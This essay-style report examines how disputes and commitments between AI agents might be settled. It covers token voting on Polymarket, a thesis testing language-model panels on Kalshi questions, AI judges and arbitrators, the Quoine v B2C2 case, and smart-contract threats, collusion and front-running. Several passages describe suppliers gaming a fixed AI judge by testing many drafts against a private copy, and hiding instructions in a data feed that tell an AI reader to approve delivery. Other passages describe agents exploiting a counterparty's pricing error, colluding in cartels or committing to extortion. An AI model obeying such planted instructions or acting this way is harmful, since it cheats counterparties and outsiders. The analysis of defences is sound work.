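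UMA sends disputed claims to the holders of its token. They submit hidden votes, then reveal them, and those who voted for the losing answer forfeit part of their stake. The hope is that each holder votes for the truth because it expects the others to. But the penalty is for disagreeing with the majority, so a voter that expects the majority to choose a wrong answer does best to vote for that answer too.

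Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle many of its bets. One of its markets in March 2025, with about $7 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's minerals deal before April. UMA's voters settled it as "yes", although the two governments didn't sign an agreement until 30 April. According to press reports, one holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

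Some traders called this an attack. Others thought the large holders had backed the answer they expected to win, to collect their rewards and avoid the penalty. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such votes in contracts, because it requires no conspiracy. A quarter of the votes is well short of a majority, so many other voters must have chosen the same answer, whatever their reasons.

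A larger dispute that summer was over the meaning of the word "suit". Polymarket's users had traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. On 24 June, he appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. UMA's voters decided that he had not worn one. Everyone could look at the photographs, so a better sensor would not have settled the dispute. The phrase "fit to the buyer's systems" is open to the same kind of disagreement.

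In August 2025, UMA began allowing only approved users to propose answers on Polymarket. This may prevent some premature claims, but token holders still make the final decision. As Kota explains, UMA's designers rely on the tokens needed to control a vote costing more than the buyer could win. But an attacker can sell the tokens afterwards and lose only the fall in their value. The potential profit also grows with every bet and contract that depends on the same voters.

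A token vote on the data-feed deal would have more ordinary problems. Voters would have to see the buyer's customer records to judge the mismatch, and few would study them carefully for a share of the fees on a contract worth 80.

### What AI models get right

Kota tested three language models on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American betting exchange, using markets that had closed in or after May 2025. The models were one from DeepSeek, Meta's Llama 3.3, and one from OpenAI, listed as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. For each question, all three received the same search results, ten at most, and each separately gave an answer and its confidence.

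The three models' majority answer was right 82.93 per cent of the time, or 83.43 per cent when the votes were weighted by confidence. The best single model was right 82.42 per cent of the time. If the models had made independent mistakes, their majority should have been right about 91 per cent of the time, but they tended to fail on the same questions. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, Llama was wrong too in 77 per cent of cases. A panel of AI judges may therefore offer much less protection than you would expect from its size.

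Agreement was still informative. The next table divides the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

When the models disagreed, the majority was right 57.82 per cent of the time. A program that answered "no" to all 1,189 questions would have scored 59 per cent. Confidence helped identify good answers only when the models agreed.

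Kota proposes to settle the confident, unanimous cases automatically, which would cover 47 per cent of the questions, and send the rest to people. In the data feed example, an adjudicator as reliable as the AI panel is on those cases would need a fine of about 31, and a careful supplier would lose less than 1 on average. On the other 626 questions, the panel's majority was right about 69 per cent of the time, just below the accuracy a careful supplier would need to sign. The panel would therefore work well for identifying and settling the clear cases, but badly as the final judge of the rest.

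Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, which the thesis attributes to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but its figures give this explanation little support. Only 88 answers changed, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. In this version, the models correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions on which all three agreed before any debate, against 88 per cent in the version without debate. Most of the drop must therefore have arisen before the debate, perhaps from differences in the prompts or between runs. The experiment gives no good reason to add a debate, but it doesn't show that debate does harm.

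All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so a panel built today would probably make fewer errors. But some of the mistakes have less to do with ability. One question asked whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would pass 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but the search had returned only old forecasts, and all three models answered "no", treating a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing had happened. Apart from the mistakes it blames on debate, the thesis describes four in detail, and all four were wrong answers of "no".

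Four examples are too few to establish a general pattern, but they suggest that the parties should word the question carefully. Suppose a model answers "no" too readily when evidence is missing. If the contract asks "Did the supplier do careful work?", the model might wrongly fine 30 per cent of careful suppliers and catch 95 per cent of careless ones. If it asks "Did the supplier do careless work?", the model might wrongly fine only 5 per cent of careful suppliers but catch just 70 per cent of careless ones. The difference between the two rates is 65 percentage points in both cases, so a fine of 46 deters carelessness equally well. The second question puts the burden of proof on the accuser, as courts usually do, and makes the deal cheaper because a careful supplier's expected loss is 2 rather than 14.

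### Why a contract dispute is harder than a bet

Kalshi's questions concern public events, which journalists report and a web search can find. The evidence about a data feed sits in two companies' private systems. Each company chooses what to show, and either may have altered its evidence before it reached a tamper-evident log. The supplier also produces both the work and much of the evidence about it, whereas someone betting on an election can rarely change the result.

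Bets also have a deadline, written criteria and a yes-or-no answer. A contract dispute may be about what the criteria mean, and the best answer may be between yes and no. If four in five of the feed's records are correct, perhaps the supplier should receive 70 and fix the others. A model that can only release or refund the full 80 will be unfair to one side.

The benchmark's questions are also easier than the disputes an adjudicator would face, because many have answers that nobody would dispute, such as the result of a football match. Parties to a contract settle the obvious cases themselves if they expect the adjudicator to get them right, so the disputes that remain will look more like the questions on which Kota's models disagreed.

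Even the benchmark's measure of success is a poor fit for disputes between agents. It counts an answer as correct if it matches Kalshi's decision, and Kalshi's staff had official sources to consult. When two agents disagree about whether a feed was "reasonably fresh", there may be no official source, and two competent arbitrators might decide differently. Researchers could build a fairer test from closed commercial arbitrations by giving the models each side's documents and comparing the models' verdicts with those of several arbitrators new to the case.

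### A judge that the parties choose in advance

The parties can avoid some arguments about correctness by agreeing, when they sign, to accept the verdict of a particular model with a particular prompt as final. Hotel ratings work this way in Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract, so nobody has to show that a hotel is really good.

Nobody can bribe the model after a dispute arises, and asking it costs almost nothing. Both sides can also test it on sample cases before they sign. If the model classifies four matching records in five as a failure, the supplier can ask for a lower standard or a higher price.

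The same predictability also makes cheating easier. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that someone could write a hotel's description to win a good rating without making the hotel any better. A supplier with its own copy of the judge can do this systematically. Suppose the judge accepts careless work 5 per cent of the time, depending on how the delivery report describes it, and each new draft has an independent chance of passing. A supplier that privately tries 50 drafts then has a 92 per cent chance of finding one that passes, and it submits only that one. A judge that seemed to catch 95 per cent of careless suppliers now catches about 8 per cent. Careful suppliers can polish their reports too, so wrongful fines almost disappear, but the fine needed to deter carelessness rises from 33 to about 390. Real drafts are not independent, so the search may take longer or fail, but it takes little enough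 effort to be worth trying.

A supplier may also attack an AI judge directly by hiding instructions in the feed. For example, a file might include an instruction for any AI reading it to approve the delivery. Tomašev and colleagues list such attempts to subvert AI checkers among the threats to delegated work.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the judge on borderline and hostile examples, fixing in advance what evidence it receives, and limiting repeated requests for a verdict. The contract can also state what new evidence would justify a second verdict. These measures stop a supplier from asking the official judge fifty times, but it can still practice on a private copy, so the choice of evidence matters most. If the judge sees only records that a neutral program samples at random from the live feed, the supplier can't improve its chances by rewording a report.

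Another option is to use a model that neither side can run privately. But then the parties can test it only through the company that hosts it, which might change or withdraw it before a dispute arises. The parties could instead agree on a list of models and draw one at random after both sides have submitted their evidence. The supplier could then no longer tune its report to a single judge, although a report that fools one model may fool the others, given how often Kota's models failed together.

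A final verdict can still be unfair, and the losing party may still go to court. If the verdict was plainly absurd, a judge would have to decide whether the parties had really agreed to be bound by it.

### What a court looked for when two programs traded

Singapore's courts faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies, and B2C2 traded on it using a program that worked without human involvement. On 19 April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut off most of the orders on the exchange. B2C2's program could no longer calculate a market price for ether in bitcoin, so it used one its programmer had set in advance, about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's software meanwhile flagged some customers' loans as too risky and forced those customers to buy ether at whatever price was on offer.

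B2C2 received about 3,090 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms, and B2C2 sued.

The records of the trades were complete and nobody disputed them. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. But both sides of these trades were programs, and the court did not think a program of this kind could know anything.

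In February 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled four to one that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. The majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. It concluded that he had done neither, and that he had chosen an extreme price to protect B2C2 in case its data failed. The majority also found that the customers' mistake concerned how the exchange worked, not the terms of the trades.

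The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he had no doubt that such a trader would have seen a serious error at once.

The majority's test worked because someone had typed in the figure of 10. Suppose a buyer's agent misreads a currency and offers 800 for the data feed instead of 80, and the supplier's agent accepts within a second. Nobody at the supplier's company has chosen or considered that price. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the deal, and the manager who wrote the prompt may have asked only for the best price available. If a court looks for a human who foresaw the mistake, it will usually find nobody, and the buyer will owe 800. Principals would then have a reason to know as little as possible about what their agents do.

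A court could treat the agent's own reasoning as the relevant knowledge. The log might show that the supplier's agent wrote "this price is clearly an error, accept before they notice", which would be strong evidence if a person had written it. With an agent, the court would first have to decide that the agent's knowledge counts as the supplier's, which goes further than holding the supplier to the agent's actions. The trial judge in *Quoine* allowed that the law might have to develop for machines that could be said to have minds of their own. Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to how a model reached its decision, and a supplier could avoid creating such evidence by using a model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

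Mance's question is easier to apply to such agents, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew. It would also leave more deals open to challenge, since a party that regretted a bargain could argue that any reasonable trader would have seen the price was wrong. The parties can reduce that risk by writing their own rule, as stock exchanges do for trades at clearly mistaken prices. A clause could cancel any deal at more than three times an agreed reference price if either side objects within an hour, though it would cover only mistakes about price.

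### Arbitrators for agents' deals

Parties that want human judgment without a court usually choose arbitration. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce a foreign arbitrator's award, with limited exceptions, but the Convention doesn't cover a token vote or a model's verdict. So the supplier could win an arbitration in one country and collect the buyer's assets in another. But arbitration is far too expensive for a deal worth 80.

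AI may lower the cost of arbitration. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb says it handles only cases argued entirely on documents and worth up to $25,000, and that human arbitrators confirm or revise its draft decisions. The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and expects savings to start at 35 to 45 per cent. Both parties have to opt in, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. A saving of that size makes a $20,000 dispute more worth pursuing but doesn't help with an $80 one, because a human still has to read the file.

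Removing the human arbitrator might put the award at risk. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors. Parties that knowingly appoint an AI judge are in a stronger position than parties that expected a human one, but they can't be sure a court will treat its verdict as an award.

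The association is also working on the record that an arbitrator would need. It and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company for the legal industry, oversee the Legal Context Protocol, a free and open standard for attaching legal terms to agents' transactions. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026), an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against a published hash. The payment then includes the hash, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms. The parties can also name the governing law and how they will settle disputes. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle are among the founding contributors.

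According to the announcement, the protocol makes the terms provable but "does not make an agreement enforceable". The notes to *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, a May 2026 podcast from the American Arbitration Association, add that it doesn't solve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority. It would therefore have helped little in the quarrel over mismatched records, beyond settling which arbitrator should hear it. That is still useful, since two agents in different countries could otherwise spend longer deciding where to hear the dispute than resolving it.

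An early copy of the Legal Context Protocol specification leaves enforcement to the parties. Its advisory section, *Level 4*, lists arbitration, escrow, reputation systems and returns procedures, and recommends choosing among them according to the value of the deal and the cost of pursuing a claim. For large numbers of small transactions, it describes resolving disputes afterwards as uneconomic and suggests having a trusted program compare what each side promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment. That program would also be an adjudicator, so the condition on an adjudicator's errors applies to it too.

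The association has an interest in a standard that directs disputes to arbitrators. It plans to give the protocol to a neutral body eventually, and the podcast mentions the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open software projects. The June announcement lists companies that contribute to the standard, but this is not evidence that agents use it.

Circle, which issues a digital currency backed by dollars, has described a more direct role for AI. In an October 2026 interview reported in EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a system for Arc, the company's blockchain. If someone hires an agent and disputes the work, AI jurors or arbitrators would assess it alongside human arbitrators before the system released the payment. Allaire also mentioned staking, but did not present the service as available.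 In early November, Circle told investors it was still working on a part of Arc for agents, with identity checks, user mandates and activity records, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace*.

Much would depend on how Circle divided the work. If AI jurors settled the easy cases and sent human arbitrators those where they disagreed or lacked confidence, as Kota recommends, the arbitrators could concentrate on a small number of hard disputes. Someone would have to pay them, and a reasonable fee for an hour of an expert's time is many times the price of most things agents buy from each other.

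## Does stronger commitment power produce cooperation?

Suppose recorded agreements bind perfectly. The code runs as written, nobody can reopen the terms, and adjudicators make no mistakes. The supplier could then safely build the data feed. But the same technology would make demands and threats credible, such as "I will accept nothing less than 99" or "pay me or I will publish your customer records".

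An agent can bind itself in this way without anyone's consent. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish multilateral commitments, which several parties must approve, from unilateral ones, which an agent can make alone. They suggest that unconditional unilateral commitments may be the easiest kind to make.

### Demanding 99 out of 100

Two agents have to divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree. With equal bargaining strength, they would normally take 50 each. Suppose one agent first deposits 200 in a program that destroys the money if the agent accepts less than 99. It will refuse an even split, because accepting 50 would cost it 200. The other agent can have 1 or nothing, so it takes 1. The two agents reach a deal, but the first gets 49 more than it would have from an even split, just by committing earlier.

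In the data-feed deal, if the buyer commits before signing to pay no more than 61, the supplier still builds the feed but gains 1 instead of 20. If the agents have no binding contract, the buyer can wait until the supplier has spent its 60 and then commit to pay no more than 1. The supplier then loses 59, compared with 10 in the ordinary hold-up. Signing a binding contract before the supplier builds prevents this loss, but it doesn't protect the supplier from a demand the buyer committed to before signing.

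If both agents commit to demanding 99, neither gets anything. The table shows what an agent receives when each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

| | Other stays flexible | Other commits to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 1 |
| Commit to 99 | 99 | 0 |

Each agent wants to commit unless the other does, in which case it wants to give way. Two strangers have no obvious way to settle who gives way. If they behave alike, the only equilibrium is for each to commit with 98 per cent probability. The deal then fails 96 per cent of the time, and each agent expects to receive about 2.

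Weaker commitment power would leave the agents better off. Suppose an attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*, and an agent whose attempt fails bargains as if it had never tried. When *q* is below 98 per cent, each agent does better by trying, whatever the other does, so both try. The deal fails if both attempts succeed, which has probability *q*². If *q* is 50 per cent, a quarter of deals fail and each agent's expected payoff is 37.5. If *q* is 90 per cent, 81 per cent of deals fail and the expected payoff falls to 9.5.

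Larger groups can avoid some of this by deciding by majority vote, an option that two agents negotiating with each other don't have. In the model of *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some minimum share. There is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains if everyone must agree, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

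### Threats that become credible

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses smart contracts using a game tree, a diagram of every sequence of moves the players could make. An agent that deploys a contract removes some of its own future moves from the tree. The other players then face a smaller tree, where a threat that failed Selten's test in the full tree can pass it.

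*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which one agent can keep a coin or hand it over, and the other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, the first agent keeps the coin, because the second would not trigger annihilation over a coin. But if the second agent has already deployed a contract that triggers annihilation unless it gets the coin, the first agent hands it over. The contract transfers the coin without creating any value.

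The victim might try to protect itself with a contract that forbids it to give in. But if the extorting agent deploys first, its contract can respond to the code of the victim's contract, for example by triggering annihilation if the victim deploys any such defence. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, since an agent can always deploy an empty contract.

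The paper also gives a fast procedure for predicting the outcome when there are two contracts and every player sees every move. With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is so hard that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. An agent may therefore be unable to predict the effect of its own contract when many others are in force.

Escrow can be vulnerable too. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two published escrow designs with the same purpose. In one, the seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item it received and lose its deposit. The other design resists such attacks. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if giving the players contracts of this kind, in any order, doesn't change its equilibria.

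*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use". For example, the same escrow that protects an honest buyer also makes ransomware more profitable. Suppose a hacker locks files worth 100 to their owner and demands payment to unlock them. If the owner thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the hacker will unlock the files after payment, the owner will pay at most 40. If a smart contract releases the key automatically on payment, the hacker can demand almost 100.

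### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Binding agreements can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. Suppose two suppliers can each tailor a feed at a cost of 60, and two buyers each want one. Competition would push the price down to about 60. The suppliers agree to charge 95 and serve one buyer each, for a profit of 35 each. Either could then charge 94, win both buyers and make 68. Cartels often break up because of this temptation, and courts won't enforce a price-fixing agreement. But if each supplier deposits 50 in a program that gives the deposit to the other supplier if the depositor undercuts, cheating earns less than keeping the agreement. The suppliers then cooperate, and each buyer pays about 35 more than under competition.

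Landis and Schwartzbach describe a similar scheme from their earlier work, in which users bid for space in the next blockchain block. One user commits to a strategy that gets its transaction included for free and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the bidders gain at the expense of the miner, who would otherwise have collected their fees.

Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate kind of failure that arises in markets and other settings where people want agents to compete. Evidence that contracts raise the signatories' total reward doesn't show that the contracts are good for everyone else.

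### Who gets the gains

A contract that harms nobody may still give almost all of its benefit to one side. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem on formal contracts in reinforcement learning, that side is the agent that proposes the contract. This is a prediction about equilibrium, and their plotted experimental results don't test it because they show the agents' total reward but not how it was divided.

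Letting both sides make proposals isn't a reliable solution. An agent may use its own proposal to steer the game towards a state where it would do better by refusing the other's contract, and then demand more for accepting. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest capping transfers, but warn that this may reduce total reward. In the data exchange described earlier, each agent gained 1 by withholding its data. Capping each transfer at 1.2 allows a penalty large enough to deter withholding and leaves the agent that accepts the contract with at least 0.8 of the total gain of 4. With a cap of 0.9, the penalty is too small, so neither agent sends its data.

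Language models also sometimes produce one-sided contracts. Wyse and colleagues tested a third type of contract in their board game, in which players promised each other points for reaching the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, 39 per cent of these contracts paid points to only one side. Contracts that listed squares were more balanced, and 49 per cent of them on such boards gave each player the same number of squares. With take-it-or-leave-it offers in the points contracts, the stronger player secured an average of 7.4 points more than it gave.

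The best evidence that contracts help comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which had six language models play four games in which each player is tempted to defect, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the contract version, every player proposed a set of payments, and the group chose one proposal by a vote in which each player could approve several. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 in the unmodified games, 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 0.80 with contracts. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the most successful models, the contract score rose to almost 1.

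The gains from contracts varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one willing to sign. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed that payments each side can commit to on its own don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The contracts in *CoopEval* were joint, and no player could commit to a demand before the proposals began, although agents on an open network could do so.

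### Intermediaries that see commitments first

An intermediary has to receive the agents' commitments, order them and make them final. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that this intermediary can profit from seeing the commitments first. It can simulate what each one will do, then insert its own just before or after it. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bids of 90 and 70 should produce a price of 70. An auctioneer that sees both bids can add a false bid of 89 and collect 19 more.

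Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete to commit first. An agent might flood the network with messages so that nobody sees its rivals' commitments in time, or bribe the intermediary to misreport them. Their argument draws on blockchains, where such behaviour is already common. The profit available there from choosing the order of transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

Front-running means trading ahead of an order you have seen. In a "sandwich attack", the attacker buys just before the victim, which raises the price the victim pays, and sells just afterwards. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack on 10 May 2025. A trader offered 0.83 ether for a token called RATO. The attacker first bought 319 million tokens, so the trader received 157 million instead of 167 million, about 6 per cent less. The attacker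 then sold its tokens and made about $128. Between October 2022 and September 2024, there were on average more than 4,400 such attacks a day.

Many traders now use private channels that hide their orders from the public queue. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that 37 per cent of the victims it studied switched to private channels within 60 days of their first attack. The channels don't always prevent attacks. The paper found 2,932 attacks on private orders in November and December 2024, and 117,581 on public ones. One operator carried out about 65 per cent of the attacks on private orders, which Mancino and Rezzoli take as a possible sign of collusion or a compromised channel.

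Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, searched six blockchains for attacks on protected orders between July 2023 and June 2026.

| Blockchain | Intended protection | Attacks found | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Orders go only to upcoming block producers | 28.0 million | Block producers at first, later trading apps |
| Tron | First come, first served | 38,567 | Attackers won the race to the producer |
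| Ethereum | Private channels | 30,607 | Auctions that showed order details to other traders |
| Base | A single operator receives all orders | 1,889 | A software fault and predictable traders |
| Arbitrum | Similar to Base | 0 | None found |
| Monad | Similar to Solana | 0 | None found |

The attackers made more than $346 million after fees, nearly all of it on Solana, where the average profit was about $12 per attack. Arbitrum's clean record doesn't prove that its design is safe, since Base has a similar record. Heimbach and colleagues point out that the counts include only the attacks that were carried out, not every attack that was possible.

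These victims were trading with a public pool at a price that moved with every order. A front-runner has much less to exploit in a data-feed contract with a fixed price of 80, because no other buyer wants the feed. The risk is greater while the agents are still negotiating. If the buyer's agent submits a binding offer to pay up to 90, an intermediary can sell that figure to the supplier, which then asks for 89.

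### Conditional and hidden commitments

One reply is to make commitments depend on what others do. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) proposes that each agent deposit money and submit a rule for responding to the others' actions. A single contract collects the rules, finds a set of actions consistent with all of them and carries it out. In the data exchange, both agents could submit "send if the other sends". Neither would risk sending its data for nothing, and neither would gain by switching to another rule. The agents don't have to read each other's code, and with two agents and two actions, each has only four possible rules.

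Sometimes no set of actions satisfies every agent's rule, as when one agent's rule is to copy the other and the other's is to do the opposite. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's model ranks this case below all others but doesn't specify what the contract should then do. With more than two agents, so many outcomes can be equilibria that the model predicts little without further restrictions. Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest considering only rules that guarantee each agent at least what it could secure by playing safe.

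Conditional commitments work well when everyone prefers the same alternative, as in the data exchange. They don't settle how to split 100, because if both agents commit to taking whatever the other leaves, every division satisfies both commitments. An agent can also use conditions for extortion, as with the contract used to demand the coin.

Commitments can also be hidden until everyone has submitted one. Each agent first publishes only the hash of its commitment and later reveals the text, or loses a deposit if it refuses. This keeps the intermediary from learning anything it can trade on and prevents agents from adapting their demands to each other's. But two agents can still both demand 99, and they find out too late to change. An agent that wants others to see its demand can also get around the secrecy by publishing a binding commitment on another blockchain before the sealed round begins.

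### Limits and approval

Hammond and colleagues recommend deciding where AI agents may use commitment devices and which commitments to permit. For example, a platform that hosts agreements could refuse to run a price-fixing contract, as a court would refuse to enforce it. The platform could also reject escrow designs that fail Landis and Schwartzbach's test, which is easy to apply to simple games with two committing parties but much harder with more parties.

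Threats are difficult to define because ordinary bargaining also attaches consequences to a refusal. "I won't buy above 70" does this, as does "I will leak your records unless you pay." One possible rule would forbid commitments that leave the other side worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. That would rule out the leak and the annihilation contract but let the buyer walk away. It would also allow a demand for 99, and protecting outsiders from cartels would take a separate rule. None of these rules binds agents on a blockchain open to any program, where they can also make side agreements.

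Hammond and colleagues also suggest relying more on identity and reputation, partly because an agent has to carry out threats to become known for them, even when doing so harms the agent itself. This may greatly reduce cooperation. In *CoopEval*, the two versions of a reputation system scored only 0.23 and 0.32, compared with 0.80 for contracts.

High-stakes commitments could require a person's approval. If that person can still intervene after the commitment takes effect, the other side may doubt the commitment, which gives principals a reason to remove the human. A person who can intervene may also fail to do so. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it.

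Requiring approval before a commitment becomes binding avoids the first problem, because nobody can withdraw the commitment afterwards. It also lets a person reject a threat or a reckless demand. But approval takes time, and when two agents split 100, the one that commits second gets 1. A principal that insists on an hour's review will lose to one whose agent commits immediately, so it has little reason to adopt the rule unless the platform imposes it on both sides.
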